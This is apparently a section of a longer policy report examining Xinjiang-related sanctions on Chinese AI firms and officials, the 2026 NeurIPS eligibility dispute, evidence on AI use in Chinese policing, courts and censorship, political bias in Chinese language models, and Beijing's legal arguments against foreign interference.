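| European Union | Global human rights sanctions regime, adopted December 2020 | Zhu Hailun, Wang Junzheng, Wang Mingshan, Chen Mingguo and the corps's public security bureau |
| Britain | Global Human Rights Sanctions Regulations 2020 | The same five |
| Canada | Special Economic Measures Act | The same five |
| United States | Global Magnitsky Act | Wang Junzheng and Chen Mingguo |

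The American list was shorter because the Treasury had sanctioned the other two men and the corps itself in 2020. Zhu had been the region's deputy Party secretary, and Wang Mingshan and Chen Mingguo had both run its police. When it listed Chen Mingguo, the EU cited his force's use of the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the police database that flagged people for possible detention. Chen thus lost the right to travel to Europe partly because of how his police used data inside China. Under the exposure explanation, Beijing fears a similar outcome from AI inspections, though the EU sanctioned Chen without needing an inspector.

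None of the three allies named a surveillance company that day, or Chen Quanguo, the man in charge of Xinjiang. Leaving him out probably made it easier for the EU's 27 members to reach the unanimous agreement they needed. Canada added him to its list in December 2024.

The sanctions had little practical effect on the four regional officials, but they mattered a good deal to Beijing politically. The EU had not imposed sanctions on China over human rights since the arms embargo that followed the Tiananmen killings of 1989. Chinese officials had long presented the accusations over Xinjiang as an American campaign to hold China back. At a meeting in Alaska days earlier, the senior diplomat Yang Jiechi had told the Americans that they did not speak for international public opinion. Thirty governments then acted together, including several that had been trying to stay out of the rivalry between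 Washington and Beijing. China retaliated the same day with sanctions on European politicians, scholars and institutions, a much broader response than it had made to the American measures of July 2020. The coordination may have alarmed Beijing, or it may have hoped to stop the EU from imposing such measures regularly.

### How many sanctions there are, and which still stand

*U.S. Sanctions Tracker*, by Irwin and Greve for the Uyghur Human Rights Project, an advocacy group in Washington, listed 117 punitive American sanctions as of July 2025, covering 60 companies and 35 officials and government agencies. The total exceeds the number of targets because it counts each measure, so Hikvision appears once for the Entity List and again for the investment ban. The 144 companies on the forced-labour list, which was last expanded in January 2025, are counted separately.

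The tracker's itemised entries add up to 113. They still include the police forensic institute that BIS removed from the Entity List in 2023 and omit the five Hikvision subsidiaries that BIS added that year. Correcting both brings the total back to 117, by coincidence, and adding the camera makers Tiandy and Uniview makes it 119. The tracker also counts some measures broadly, such as the investment ban on Huawei, which has aims beyond Xinjiang. Because BIS paused new listings in late 2025, the figure has probably not grown much since.

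Most of the measures continue by default. The American asset freezes have no end date, although the President has to renew the national emergency behind them every year. The investment ban depends on a similar renewal, and Megvii and CloudWalk were still in the Treasury's database in March 2026. The forced-labour act runs until December 2029, unless the President certifies earlier that China has ended mass internment, forced labour and other gross abuses of Uyghurs. The British and Canadian sanctions on officials are also open-ended. The EU's are less secure because the underlying regime, which ministers last extended in 2023 for three years, comes up for renewal in December 2026. As far as is publicly known, the trade truce between Washington and Beijing has not led the United States to take any Xinjiang official off its list.

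### Joint research

Neither the Entity List nor the investment ban prohibits a professor in California from writing a paper with an engineer at SenseTime. Export rules can apply if the professor sends unpublished technology to a listed company, but they do not cover published research. Universities have often been more cautious than the law requires. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology ended a research partnership with iFlytek in early 2020, a few months after BIS listed the company.

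Chinese and American scientists have also been writing fewer AI papers together, though sanctions are probably a small part of the reason. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications from 25 years, found that AI collaboration between the two countries peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). That was the year of the first Xinjiang listings, but also the last before the pandemic closed borders. The US Justice Department was by then prosecuting academics under its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that ended up mainly targeting scholars of Chinese descent. Scientists who spoke to The Wire China blamed that programme and visa restrictions for the decline, and one said colleagues worried even about giving a talk at a Chinese university.

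### The NeurIPS dispute

A non-profit foundation in California runs the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), where many of the most influential AI papers first appear. According to one analysis cited by The Wire China, in 2025 China overtook the United States in papers presented there, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor.

In the handbook for that year's conference, published on 23 March 2026, the organisers wrote that American law forbade them to provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned institutions, and that they could not accept papers from them. They linked to OFAC's general search tool, which combines several lists with very different legal effects. It brings up SDNs, with whom Americans are barred from almost all dealings, but also companies such as SenseTime and Megvii, whose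 shares Americans may not buy. By relying on this tool, the organisers treated an investment ban as a ban on submitting papers. iFlytek, which was on the Entity List but not under the investment ban, should not have come up.

The China Computer Federation, the main professional society in the field, replied two days later. Its statement, reproduced in 詹's *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (2026), accused NeurIPS of politicising academic exchange. The federation urged all Chinese computer scientists to stop reviewing for the conference and submitting papers to it. It said it would drop NeurIPS from its catalogue of recommended conferences, which Chinese universities use to judge their staff, if the conference did not promptly correct its mistake. The Chinese Association of Automation also called for a boycott, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026).

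On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the state-backed umbrella body for scientific societies, joined in. It objected that the NeurIPS organisers were excluding Chinese institutions on the basis of a unilateral American list, according to Tang's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (2026). CAST announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it would no longer pay for scholars to attend NeurIPS 2026 or count papers from that conference as representative achievements in applications for its own grants. The penalty was narrower than some reports suggested, because CAST still recognised the academic influence of such papers if Chinese societies had evaluated them.

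Baptista reported for Reuters that NeurIPS backed down the same day, soon after CAST's announcement. NeurIPS (2026) said the link covered "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than the conference had to follow. It blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and apologised.

The organisers faced other pressure besides the boycott. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no ties to a listed institution, had refused to review papers, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. The original rule was also hard to defend, because a ban on buying shares has nothing to do with peer review. NeurIPS would probably have had to correct it eventually, but would hardly have done so within four days without the threat of losing so many authors and reviewers.

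Sanctions over Xinjiang still affect the conference after the correction. Under NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* rules, the organisers refuse papers from SDNs and from anyone they reasonably believe is affiliated with one. (The rules wrongly place OFAC in the State Department; it is part of the Treasury.) Huawei and SenseTime may submit. But the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps is an SDN, and it helps to run Shihezi University, so the wording of the rule would allow the organisers to turn away the university's computer scientists.

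It is also unclear whether American law requires even this much. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), a blog analysis, notes that no court has decided whether peer review is a prohibited service. In 2004 OFAC dropped a demand that journals obtain permission to edit papers from embargoed countries. In 2019 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers, then lifted the restriction within days, after the Commerce Department clarified its rules. Both episodes ended with official guidance, but NeurIPS changed its position in 2026 only by reinterpreting its obligations, and it could do so again.

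The Chinese societies objected to exclusion. They wanted foreign reviewers to keep examining Chinese research, which does not fit a general fear of outside scrutiny. This is only modest evidence about AI inspections, since authors choose what to submit and an inspector would also want to see what they held back. The dispute also shows that if an international body overseeing AI operated under American law, US sanctions could restrict which Chinese institutions it dealt with.

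CAST did not relent after the apology. In April one Chinese scientist told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit to NeurIPS because they feared a paper there would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. Meanwhile, CAST was asking the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how those conferences could become more competitive. Sixteen of its affiliated societies then launched a joint initiative on AI governance that condemned "technological hegemony" and academic barriers, CoinGeek reported, citing Xinhua.

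The break was far from complete. A Peking University researcher stayed on the organising committee as a tutorial chair. The conference opens at the TikTok Entertainment Centre in Sydney on 6 December 2026, and Liu Tie-Yan, the founding president of Beijing's Zhongguancun Academy, is due to speak on 8 December. He will be the first scholar employed by a mainland Chinese university or research institute to give an invited talk on the main stage, according to 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026).

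## What critics say about AI use inside China, and how Beijing answers on the facts

Critics of AI use in China make three separate complaints. Police use AI to watch people and decide whom to question. Internet companies use it to delete what the government doesn't want anyone to read. And Chinese language models, many of which anyone abroad can download, repeat official positions on subjects such as Taiwan and Xinjiang. Beijing disputes much of the evidence about policing but hardly disputes the censorship, because published law requires it. A government has less reason to fear exposure of something it has already announced, so the evidence about policing matters most for the exposure explanation.

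### The police app in Xinjiang

The best technical evidence comes from a phone app that officials used to exchange information with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the police database in Xinjiang. Researchers obtained a copy in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a security firm in Berlin, to reverse engineer it. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* set out the results in 2019. The engineers had no password and did not connect to the police servers, so they worked from the app's code and the screens they could rebuild from it. Someone who already knew the app recognised the screenshots.

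The app told officials to record a person's height, blood type, religious and political status, car, bank account and relatives, and to link it all to the national identity number. It also sent them "investigative missions", which were orders to look into someone the platform had flagged. Reasons for a mission included:

- using more electricity than normal
- buying petrol for a car registered to someone else
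- staying abroad "too long"
- having a phone that had dropped off the network
- being related to someone who had a new phone number

An officer sent to ask about electricity use picked an explanation from a menu, such as new appliances, building work or farming, and then stated whether the police should investigate further. When the platform recognised someone at a checkpoint, it could direct officers to collect information, hold the person for interrogation or arrest them immediately. Officials also had to log the use of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp. One woman told Human Rights Watch that police found WhatsApp on her husband's phone and that the authorities took him to a camp shortly afterwards.

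Much of this seemed to run on simple rules, such as flagging a driver for investigation if someone else owned the car. Human Rights Watch could not tell whether the central system used more sophisticated methods, so AI may have played only a small part in the most notorious case of repression attributed to it. The app could match a face to an identity card. It also contained login code from Megvii's Face++, but Human Rights Watch established that this code did not work, and Megvii said it had no connection with the platform. BIS never published its evidence for listing Megvii, so outsiders can't tell whether the app influenced the decision.

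Most of the triggers made no mention of religion or ethnicity, which gives some support to one of Beijing's replies. In China Daily's *What's false and what's true on China-related human rights matters* (2020), the foreign ministry said that surveillance in Xinjiang did not target any ethnic group, and that cameras by themselves could not. But the Associated Press (2025) found that officials there also rated people as high, medium or low risk, often with a 100-point score that fell if someone had a beard, was aged 15 to 55 or was Uyghur. Even if a rule about electricity meters is neutral on paper, that score could influence whose explanation an officer believes.

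### From an alert to a camp

The app's code shows what officials had to ask, but not what happened to people afterwards. A leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture provides some of that information. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang’s Muslims* (2020) reports that the platform had apparently flagged the people on the list, and that officials then assessed them and sent them to camps. At least formally, officials made the decision to detain.

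The UN human rights office (OHCHR) also used the analysis of the app in its August 2022 assessment. It found that the available material suggested "a consistent pattern of invasive electronic surveillance" that could be, and was, directed at Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. It thought the policy was probably discriminatory and, in its gravest finding, concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. OHCHR did not base any finding on a leaked document alone. More than a third of the people it interviewed had not told their stories publicly before, which lowers the risk that they were repeating one another.

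OHCHR's findings on surveillance are more tentative than those on detention, and rest largely on documents that others had already published. The main investigations also have overlapping sources, so they corroborate one another less than their number suggests. OHCHR cited reporting on a leaked police database by the journalist Yael Grauer, who later obtained the emails and database that started the Associated Press investigation.

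China's mission in Geneva said the assessment presumed guilt and relied on "disinformation and lies fabricated by anti-China forces", CGTN (2022) reported. Another official statement, in China Daily, attributed the main evidence to "a few anti-China separatists" and accused OHCHR of ignoring information from the Chinese government. This last accusation is weak, because OHCHR drew much of its evidence from official Chinese material and annexed China's response to its assessment. It had also sent Beijing a detailed request for information in March 2021 and received no formal response.

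The spokesperson had a better point about the High Commissioner, Michelle Bachelet. Her statement after visiting China in May 2022 was much milder than the assessment her office published three months later, but she had said that the visit was not an investigation.

Beijing's most informative rebuttal came in April 2021, when officials said they had checked 12,050 names in the Xinjiang Victims Database, an online register of people reported missing or detained. They said 1,342 of the names were invented but confirmed that the other 10,708 belonged to real people. By their account, 6,962 of these people were living normally, 3,244 had criminal convictions, 264 were abroad and 238 had died. According to OHCHR, the officials released neither the names nor the court decisions, so a family abroad still could not tell which group a relative was in.

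### The answer from counter-terrorism

Beijing mainly defends the measures as a way to fight terrorism. Xinhua's *Fact Check* denies that the dispute over Xinjiang concerns human rights, ethnicity or religion. The foreign ministry said in 2020 that since 2014 the region had broken up 1,588 violent groups, arrested 12,995 terrorists and seized 2,052 explosive devices, and that it had gone more than three years without an attack.

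The threat Beijing cites had a real basis. There were attacks inside China, and OHCHR noted reports of Uyghurs fighting with armed groups in Syria and Afghanistan. If the attacks did stop, part of the campaign may have helped stop them.

The scale of the surveillance is still hard to justify on the government's own figures. Even if all 12,995 people arrested were Uyghur terrorists, they would be about one in 900 Uyghurs, whereas the platform collected data on everyone in the region. The government also reported punishing 30,645 people for illegal religious activities over the same period, more than twice the number of alleged terrorists. Human Rights Watch found only one form in the app that appeared to use the word "terrorism".

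China's 131-page reply to the UN assessment included a long chronology of extremist violence, according to the Macau Daily Times. The chronology supports the claim that Xinjiang had a security problem, but it is not a reason to treat a relative's new phone number as a sign of one.

### American technology in Chinese policing

The Associated Press spent three years on its investigation. Kang (2025) explained in *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role in China's digital police* that reporters spoke to more than 100 sources. They also read classified papers from a Chinese military contractor, more than 20,000 leaked emails from the surveillance company Landasoft, and over 4,000 procurement bids. Three outside experts judged the classified papers authentic.

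Landasoft sold software that police in Xinjiang used to flag people for detention. It had once resold IBM's i2, a program that helps police analyse connections between people, and its staff wrote in emails that they had copied i2 and adapted it for Chinese customers. IBM replied that it had cut ties with Landasoft in 2014, had banned sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015, and had no record of selling i2 to the Xinjiang police. Both accounts can be true, since Landasoft would not have needed to keep buying i2 if it had copied it.

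Other American companies kept selling for longer. The Associated Press reported that Dell and its then subsidiary VMware sold storage and cloud software to police, or to organisations that gave police data, in Tibet and Xinjiang as late as 2022. Dell said it carried out rigorous checks to comply with export controls. Thermo Fisher promised in 2019 to stop selling DNA equipment in Xinjiang, but in 2025 it was still advertising kits to Chinese police as suitable for "ethnic minorities like Uyghurs and Tibetans". It kept the wording on its website until reporters asked about it that August.

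The agency also concluded that American companies had "to a large degree designed and built" China's surveillance state. That is harder to establish than the individual sales, because tenders and brochures show only what police wanted to buy and suppliers hoped to sell. Even so, the investigation weakens Washington's position, because the United States was punishing Chinese firms for supplying police in Xinjiang while some American companies were still doing the same, apparently legally.

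### Police, courts and prisons now

The police app that Human Rights Watch studied dates from November 2017, so it is strong evidence of how the platform worked at the height of the detentions but only weak evidence of current practice in Xinjiang. No comparable leak shows whether the same triggers still apply, and Kang reported that public records inside China were becoming harder to obtain. But OHCHR noted that the laws behind the campaign were still in place even if the camps had closed.

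More recent evidence covers China as a whole. For *The party's AI*, a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) collected tenders, state media reports and social media posts by police, courts and prisons. They did not check most of the claims in detail, and warned that officials and vendors both had a motive to exaggerate. Their material is a better guide to what Chinese agencies want from AI than to what the technology already does.

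A 2023 tender for the town of Zhangjiang in Shanghai required software that could detect illegally parked cars and raise an alarm when a crowd gathered. Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that it had added DeepSeek's R1 model to the system that pools its city data. Police in Weiyuan, a county in Gansu province, said the same month that their DeepSeek platform could analyse suspects' movements and vehicles. DeepSeek had become famous only weeks earlier, and offices all over China were announcing that they used it, so some of these announcements may reflect the trend more than police work.

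The evidence on prosecutors is better. iFlytek built Shanghai's "206 System", which assembles case files and advises on whether to arrest a suspect or suspend a sentence. Two academics with inside access found that decisions on arrest and bail drew on more than 50 variables, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants what the system recommended, but not what data it used or how accurate it was. In a newer Shanghai system, a prosecutor who wants to drop a case the model recommends prosecuting has to explain why and get approval, so agreeing with the model is less work.

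China's Supreme People's Court says AI may assist judges but will never make rulings. Brazilian courts have also developed or adopted more than 140 AI programs, and researchers found racial disparities in an American program that predicts reoffending. Ryan and colleagues argue that AI is more dangerous in a system where defence lawyers are weak and the Communist Party controls the police, the prosecutors and the courts. Chinese prosecutors reported only 418 acquittals in 2024, which supports this argument.

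Panyu Prison in Guangzhou introduced a face recognition roll call that flags inmates who appear angry, so that a psychologist can step in. Many psychologists doubt that software can reliably read emotions from faces.

The Chinese state is paying to build language models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, with the declared aim of monitoring and controlling what people say in those languages. This is the most direct link between language models and the treatment of minorities. The state is funding the work because commercial models such as DeepSeek's handle these languages too poorly for monitoring, and companies have little reason to improve them for so few customers.

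### Doubts about who pays

Chinese officials often dismiss ASPI because of its funders. The Australian defence department is the largest, and arms manufacturers and the US State Department have also contributed. The Human Rights Foundation, an American advocacy group, paid for the 2025 study. At the April 2021 press conference, the Xinjiang government's spokesman Xu Guixiang also attacked ASPI's data, claiming that 343 of the 380 suspected detention sites on its map, all but 37, were ordinary schools, hospitals, offices, homes and shops. VOA, a US government-funded broadcaster, rated the claim false.

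ASPI's funding is a good reason to read its interpretations with care, and some of them are sweeping. Ryan and colleagues, for instance, call meaningful human oversight of AI in Chinese courts "structurally impossible", which a collection of tenders cannot prove. But the funding does not make a tender from a Chinese town government less genuine. The objection also has little force against Human Rights Watch, which does not accept government money.

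### Foreign cameras and China's own rules

In a 2020 rebuttal, China's foreign ministry compared surveillance in Xinjiang with surveillance in Britain and the United States. The ministry said Britain had about six million cameras, one for every ten people. It also cited face recognition at 20 American airports and a New York police network that screens information on phones and watches streets. It claimed that what Xinjiang had done "pales significantly in comparison".

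The ministry gave no camera count for Xinjiang, and China does not publish a national total. Outside estimates are in the hundreds of millions, and one that Ryan and colleagues cite puts a single national programme at 600 million cameras, or more than four for every ten people. The comparison with the United States is fairer for secret data collection, as Snowden's disclosures showed.

Camera counts also leave out whether people can challenge the surveillance. Ed Bridges, a resident of Cardiff, sued the South Wales Police over live face recognition, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had used it unlawfully. According to Human Rights Watch, residents of Xinjiang had no formal way even to find out what data the police platform held.

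China now has its own limits on face recognition, which took effect on 1 June 2025. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, issued them with the Ministry of Public Security. They address a public grievance. In 2019 Guo Bing, a law lecturer, sued a Hangzhou wildlife park that had begun requiring face scans from season-ticket holders, and a court later ordered the park to delete his data.

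The rules bind organisations that process facial data in China, such as shops, hotels, employers and housing managers. An organisation must have a specific purpose and a real need, and it must tell people what it is doing. If it relies on their consent, it must ask for it separately. It generally cannot make a face scan the only way to prove identity when another method would do. The rules ban face recognition equipment in hotel rooms, changing rooms and toilets. Anyone who stores the facial data of 100,000 people must register with the authorities. Research and algorithm training are exempt.

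The 2025 rules do not exempt the police by name, but they restrict them very little. They allow face recognition equipment in public places where public security requires it, and the police can usually claim that it does. China's general privacy law also lets state bodies process personal data without consent when they need it for their legal duties. A customer can use the 2025 rules to object to a face scan at a gym, but the rules do not stop the police from comparing every face at a railway station with a watch list, which is the practice critics complain about.

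### Censorship of content

AI now does much of the routine work of online censorship in China. Software scans posts, images and live video, removes what is clearly forbidden and passes doubtful cases to human reviewers. Ryan and colleagues read more than 100 job advertisements for these reviewers and found that employers still wanted "political acumen", because software handles satire, coded jokes and sudden changes in the official line poorly. Tencent and Baidu sell their moderation systems to smaller companies, which must also police their users but for which building their own systems would be expensive.

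Censorship can also aid surveillance. Tencent's system gives users risk scores based on their behaviour, and one version can check workplace group chats. Baidu says it has helped the police in more than 100 criminal cases. Its tools for this work focus on fraud and cybercrime, but a company could use the same channel to report a political post.

Beijing does not deny any of this in principle. Rules in force since March 2022 require recommendation algorithms to "adhere to mainstream values" and spread "positive energy". Officials describe the work as managing public opinion and present it as a normal duty of government. They keep the details secret, such as which words are currently on the blocklists.

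### Political bias in exported models

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. The evaluation included politically sensitive questions, which staff also put to American models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Staff counted how often the answers repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives that the centre considered inaccurate or misleading. The DeepSeek models did so four times as often as the American ones.

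The Commerce Department also runs the Entity List and promotes American AI abroad, and its staff decided which narratives counted as misleading. The test was not designed to check whether American models repeat narratives Washington favours. But other researchers have found similar patterns in Chinese models, so the result is unlikely to be invented.

Ryan and colleagues tested images, which earlier studies had mostly ignored. They chose 160 pictures on 12 sensitive topics, such as the Tiananmen killings and Uyghur protests, plus control pictures. They asked four Chinese models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to describe each picture and explain its significance in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They ran two of the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's GLM, on American and Singapore-based hosts to separate what was in the model from what the host had added.

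| Model and host | Response to sensitive images |
|---|---|
| Qwen, through Alibaba's international service | Answered fewer than 30 per cent |
| Qwen, through an American host | Answered 98 per cent in English, 80 per cent in simplified Chinese and 65 per cent in traditional Chinese |
| GLM, through Zhipu's own service | Answered none on Party leaders or Uyghur protests |
| GLM, through an American host | Answered nearly all |

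GLM's refusals came almost entirely from a filter around the model. Some of Qwen's persisted on an American host, so those came from training. Alibaba's filter was also crude. It blocked some pictures from a control set of protests unrelated to China, which included Black Lives Matter marches.

Models could give biased answers even when they didn't refuse. When Baidu's Ernie was shown a Uyghur rally and asked about it in traditional Chinese, it produced a complaint about "aggressive interference in China's internal affairs". When asked in English, it gave a fairly balanced description that mentioned the allegations of repression.

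The test results call for caution, partly because the researchers told each model its name and developer. This encouraged some models to recite their content rules and may have made them answer less freely than in ordinary use. American models also gave guarded answers. ChatGPT would not identify the former Chinese president Hu Jintao and described him only as a man in formal attire, probably because of OpenAI's privacy rules. Outsiders who see only the answer can't always tell political censorship from ordinary corporate caution.

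In *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, Wang (2026) argued that such controls remain in Chinese models when others build on them. Wang cited a chatbot in Uganda, built on Alibaba's Qwen, that repeated Beijing's narratives about China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. Some companies that adapted DeepSeek's models had tried to remove the bias, not always successfully, and others had not tried.

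Wang's argument relies on other people's tests, and one of its figures looks doubtful. Wang reports that Chinese models accounted for over half of global token use in February 2026 (tokens are the units of text a model processes). Nobody publishes a worldwide count, so the figure probably describes traffic through a marketplace where developers rent models.

Wang sees the spread of these models as part of a wider effort by Beijing to shape international norms, but the bias itself may be a side effect of domestic regulation. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", and developers have to test for forbidden content before release. The rules cover services offered to the public inside China, but a company that trains one model for customers at home and abroad will export the effects of those rules, whether or not Beijing wants it to. The models'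 better answers in English fit this explanation, since a propaganda campaign aimed at foreigners would presumably have started with English.

Beijing could not hide this bias even if it wanted to, because anyone can download Qwen or DeepSeek and repeat the tests without permission or access to a Chinese data centre.

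## How Beijing argues and acts against what it calls interference

Beijing disputes much of the evidence about Xinjiang, but it also argues that foreign governments would have no right to act on that evidence even if it were accurate. The second argument matters more for AI oversight because it applies to accurate reports as much as to false ones.

### What the spokesmen said

On 8 October 2019, the day after BIS announced the first 28 listings, Geng Shuang, then a foreign ministry spokesman, called Xinjiang "purely China's internal affairs" and dismissed the accusations as pretexts for meddling (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Geng Shuang's Regular Press Conference on October 8, 2019*, 2019). He said that the policies there were lawful counter-terrorism, that all 25 million residents supported them, and that Washington should withdraw the listings. A reporter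 asked whether China understood why people abroad worried about technology being used to repress Muslims. Geng objected to the reporter's phrase "reeducation camps" and said that only a few countries were concerned, but did not mention the technology.

When BIS announced nine more listings in May 2020, Zhao Lijian repeated the passage about Xinjiang almost word for word. But in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on May 25, 2020* (2020) he opened with a new complaint, that Washington had "overstretched the concept of national security" and abused export controls. Ten days earlier, the United States had moved to cut Huawei off from chips made with American tools. By July 2021 this complaint had become more prominent. According to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on July 9, 2021* (2021), Wang called the Entity List a tool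 for suppressing Chinese companies "under the pretext of human rights" and a means of destabilising Xinjiang and containing China, and mentioned interference only at the end.

The commerce ministry, known as MOFCOM, has always put more weight on trade. When the United States added more than 40 Chinese organisations to its forced-labour list on 31 July 2026, MOFCOM called the move "a typical act of economic coercion" and did not use the words "internal affairs". The two ministries' statements show that by 2020 Beijing had two complaints, one about meddling in Xinjiang and one about holding back Chinese industry, and that it could make either without the other. These few statements are thin evidence that Beijing changed its mind.

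The eight listed companies made a different argument in October 2019, saying that Washington had offered no factual evidence against them, according to *Blacklisting of Chinese tech companies slammed* (Ma and Wang, 2019). Hikvision added that it had spent the previous year talking to American officials to clear up what it called misunderstandings, and that punishing it anyway would discourage other companies from talking to them. Hikvision had an obvious interest in appearing cooperative, but its complaint is still a practical objection to opening up to any inspector, because a company that expects a penalty whatever it discloses has little reason to disclose anything.

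### The argument and the law

The ministry's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A state alone decides its internal affairs.
2. Policing and counter-terrorism in Xinjiang are internal affairs of China.
3. Foreign sanctions and condemnation are attempts to change them.
4. Sanctions and condemnation are therefore interference.

Few governments would dispute the first premise, but it leaves open which affairs are internal. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, held in a 1923 case about nationality decrees in Tunis and Morocco that the answer changes as international relations develop. Once a state has made a treaty on a subject, it can no longer treat that subject as purely internal.

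The main difficulty with Beijing's claim that human rights in Xinjiang are an internal affair is that China has accepted international obligations on them. It joined the convention against racial discrimination in 1981 and ratified the convention against torture in 1988. Those treaties apply in Urumqi if police single people out by ethnicity or a guard beats a detainee. China also joined the consensus behind the Vienna Declaration of 1993, in which 171 states called the protection of human rights "a legitimate concern of the international community". The declaration is not binding, and Beijing can also cite its calls for states to bear national and regional particularities in mind and to refrain from unilateral measures that break international law and obstruct trade.

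Beijing can more convincingly reply that a matter of international concern is not automatically a matter for the US Commerce Department. The two conventions leave supervision to committees of experts. China reports to both committees but has refused stronger checks. When the torture committee receives reliable signs of systematic torture, it can open an inquiry and, if the government agrees, visit the country. China opted out of that procedure when it ratified the convention. Both China and the United States also declined to let the International Court of Justice settle disputes under either treaty. China made these choices decades before any sanctions on surveillance camera companies.

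The Chinese government has sometimes let investigators in. Manfred Nowak, then the UN's special rapporteur on torture, visited detention sites in Beijing, Lhasa and Urumqi in 2005. He reported that security officers had watched his team and tried to keep some people from meeting him.

Other governments have a legal interest in whether China complies with these treaties. In *Belgium v. Senegal* (2012), the International Court of Justice held that any party to the torture convention can demand that another party comply, even if none of the victims are its own citizens. But the ruling was about who may bring a claim, and lawyers still disagree about whether states that have suffered no injury may also suspend obligations they owe to the offender.

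Many of the Xinjiang measures are what lawyers call retorsion, meaning acts that are unfriendly but lawful. A government is generally free to refuse a visa or to stop its companies from selling something, unless it has promised otherwise in a treaty. China's own entry bans on foreign politicians are another example. Import bans and asset freezes need more justification because they are more likely to conflict with trade agreements or the protection of property.

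Beijing's third premise, that the measures are meant to change Chinese policy, is largely right. The forced-labour act can end early only if policy in Xinjiang changes, so that law at least is an attempt to change it. American officials say that some of the measures only keep American goods and money out of abuses, which would not require China to change anything.

Trying to change another state's policy is not in itself interference, since most diplomacy does that. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that intervention is unlawful when it uses coercion on matters that a state may decide freely. The court found that the United States had intervened unlawfully by arming and training the Contra rebels. The United States had also stopped aid to Nicaragua in 1981, cut the country's sugar quota by 90 per cent in 1983 and imposed a full trade embargo in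 1985, but the court declined to treat these economic measures as a breach of the non-intervention principle. Refusing to sell chips to Hikvision is a much milder measure than a full embargo on a small, poor country at war, so it hardly qualifies as unlawful intervention, and a critical speech is further still from qualifying.

The ruling gives Washington only limited support. The court dealt with the point in one sentence, without explaining how much economic pressure would amount to coercion. It also found that the embargo had violated a friendship treaty between the two countries. And a 1970 UN General Assembly declaration, which the judges relied on elsewhere in the case, says states may not use economic measures to coerce another state into subordinating its sovereign rights. Beijing can therefore cite a credible text, but no judgment that applies it to sanctions like these.

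*Hitting back* (2026), an opinion article in China Daily, described sanctions as "instruments of coercion". Many governments agree in principle, and the UN General Assembly regularly condemns unilateral sanctions over the opposition of Western countries. Beijing does allow some foreign inquiry in Xinjiang. In May 2024 it invited Alena Douhan, the UN expert on unilateral sanctions, on a visit that included the region, and afterwards she urged the sanctioning states to lift their measures. Her job was to study the effects of sanctions, so her visit did not test the allegations behind them.

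Beijing's strongest complaint is that American measures reach people in third countries. A European supplier can face penalties for sending a Chinese company goods with enough American parts, although no European parliament voted for the restriction. Foreign banks also end up enforcing American asset freezes. American allies have objected to this reach too. Since 1996, European Union law has forbidden the bloc's companies to comply with certain American sanctions, at first mainly those on Cuba.

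Chinese officials also say that Western governments are selective about their targets. In July 2021 Wang Wenbin cited discrimination against people of Asian and African descent, abuses in immigrant detention centres and the killing of civilians by Western forces abroad. The double standard is real and is a reason to suspect that Washington has more than one motive, but it does not make the detentions in Xinjiang an internal affair.

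Wang's answer also weakens Beijing's case. A reporter from Chinese state television had asked him about claims that China was criticising Western countries at the UN Human Rights Council and so doing what it had always opposed. Wang replied that China and other developing countries were expressing "legitimate concerns". If such criticism is legitimate, condemnation alone can't be interference, and Beijing's objection has to rest on the sanctions.

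Beijing also uses economic pressure in response to opinions that foreigners express. When Geng condemned the first listings, Chinese state television had just halted broadcasts of American basketball because the general manager of the Houston Rockets had supported protesters in Hong Kong. A journalist asked Geng whether managers of foreign teams should be free to speak their minds in their own countries. He answered that people who cooperate with China ought to know Chinese public opinion.

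### The vote at the Human Rights Council

The interference argument has done better in diplomacy than in law. On 6 October 2022, five weeks after the UN human rights office published its assessment of Xinjiang, a group of mostly Western countries asked the Human Rights Council to debate it at the next session. The motion did not condemn China or propose an investigation, but the council's 47 member states rejected it by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. It was only the second proposal voted down in the council's 16 years.

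China's ambassador, Chen Xu, warned before the vote that any other developing country could be the next target. Several Muslim-majority countries voted with China, including Indonesia, Pakistan, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan. Somalia voted for the debate, and Malaysia abstained.

Beijing can fairly cite the vote as evidence that the pressure over Xinjiang does not come from the whole world, since even a request to discuss a report by the UN's own staff failed to win a majority. But the council did not decide whether the report was accurate or whether a debate would have been interference. Only 19 of the 47 members sided with China, and their reasons may have included Chinese loans, trade, or a wish to keep their own prisons off the agenda. At the end of the same month, 50 countries signed a statement in the General Assembly criticising China over Xinjiang, and 66 signed one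 defending China.

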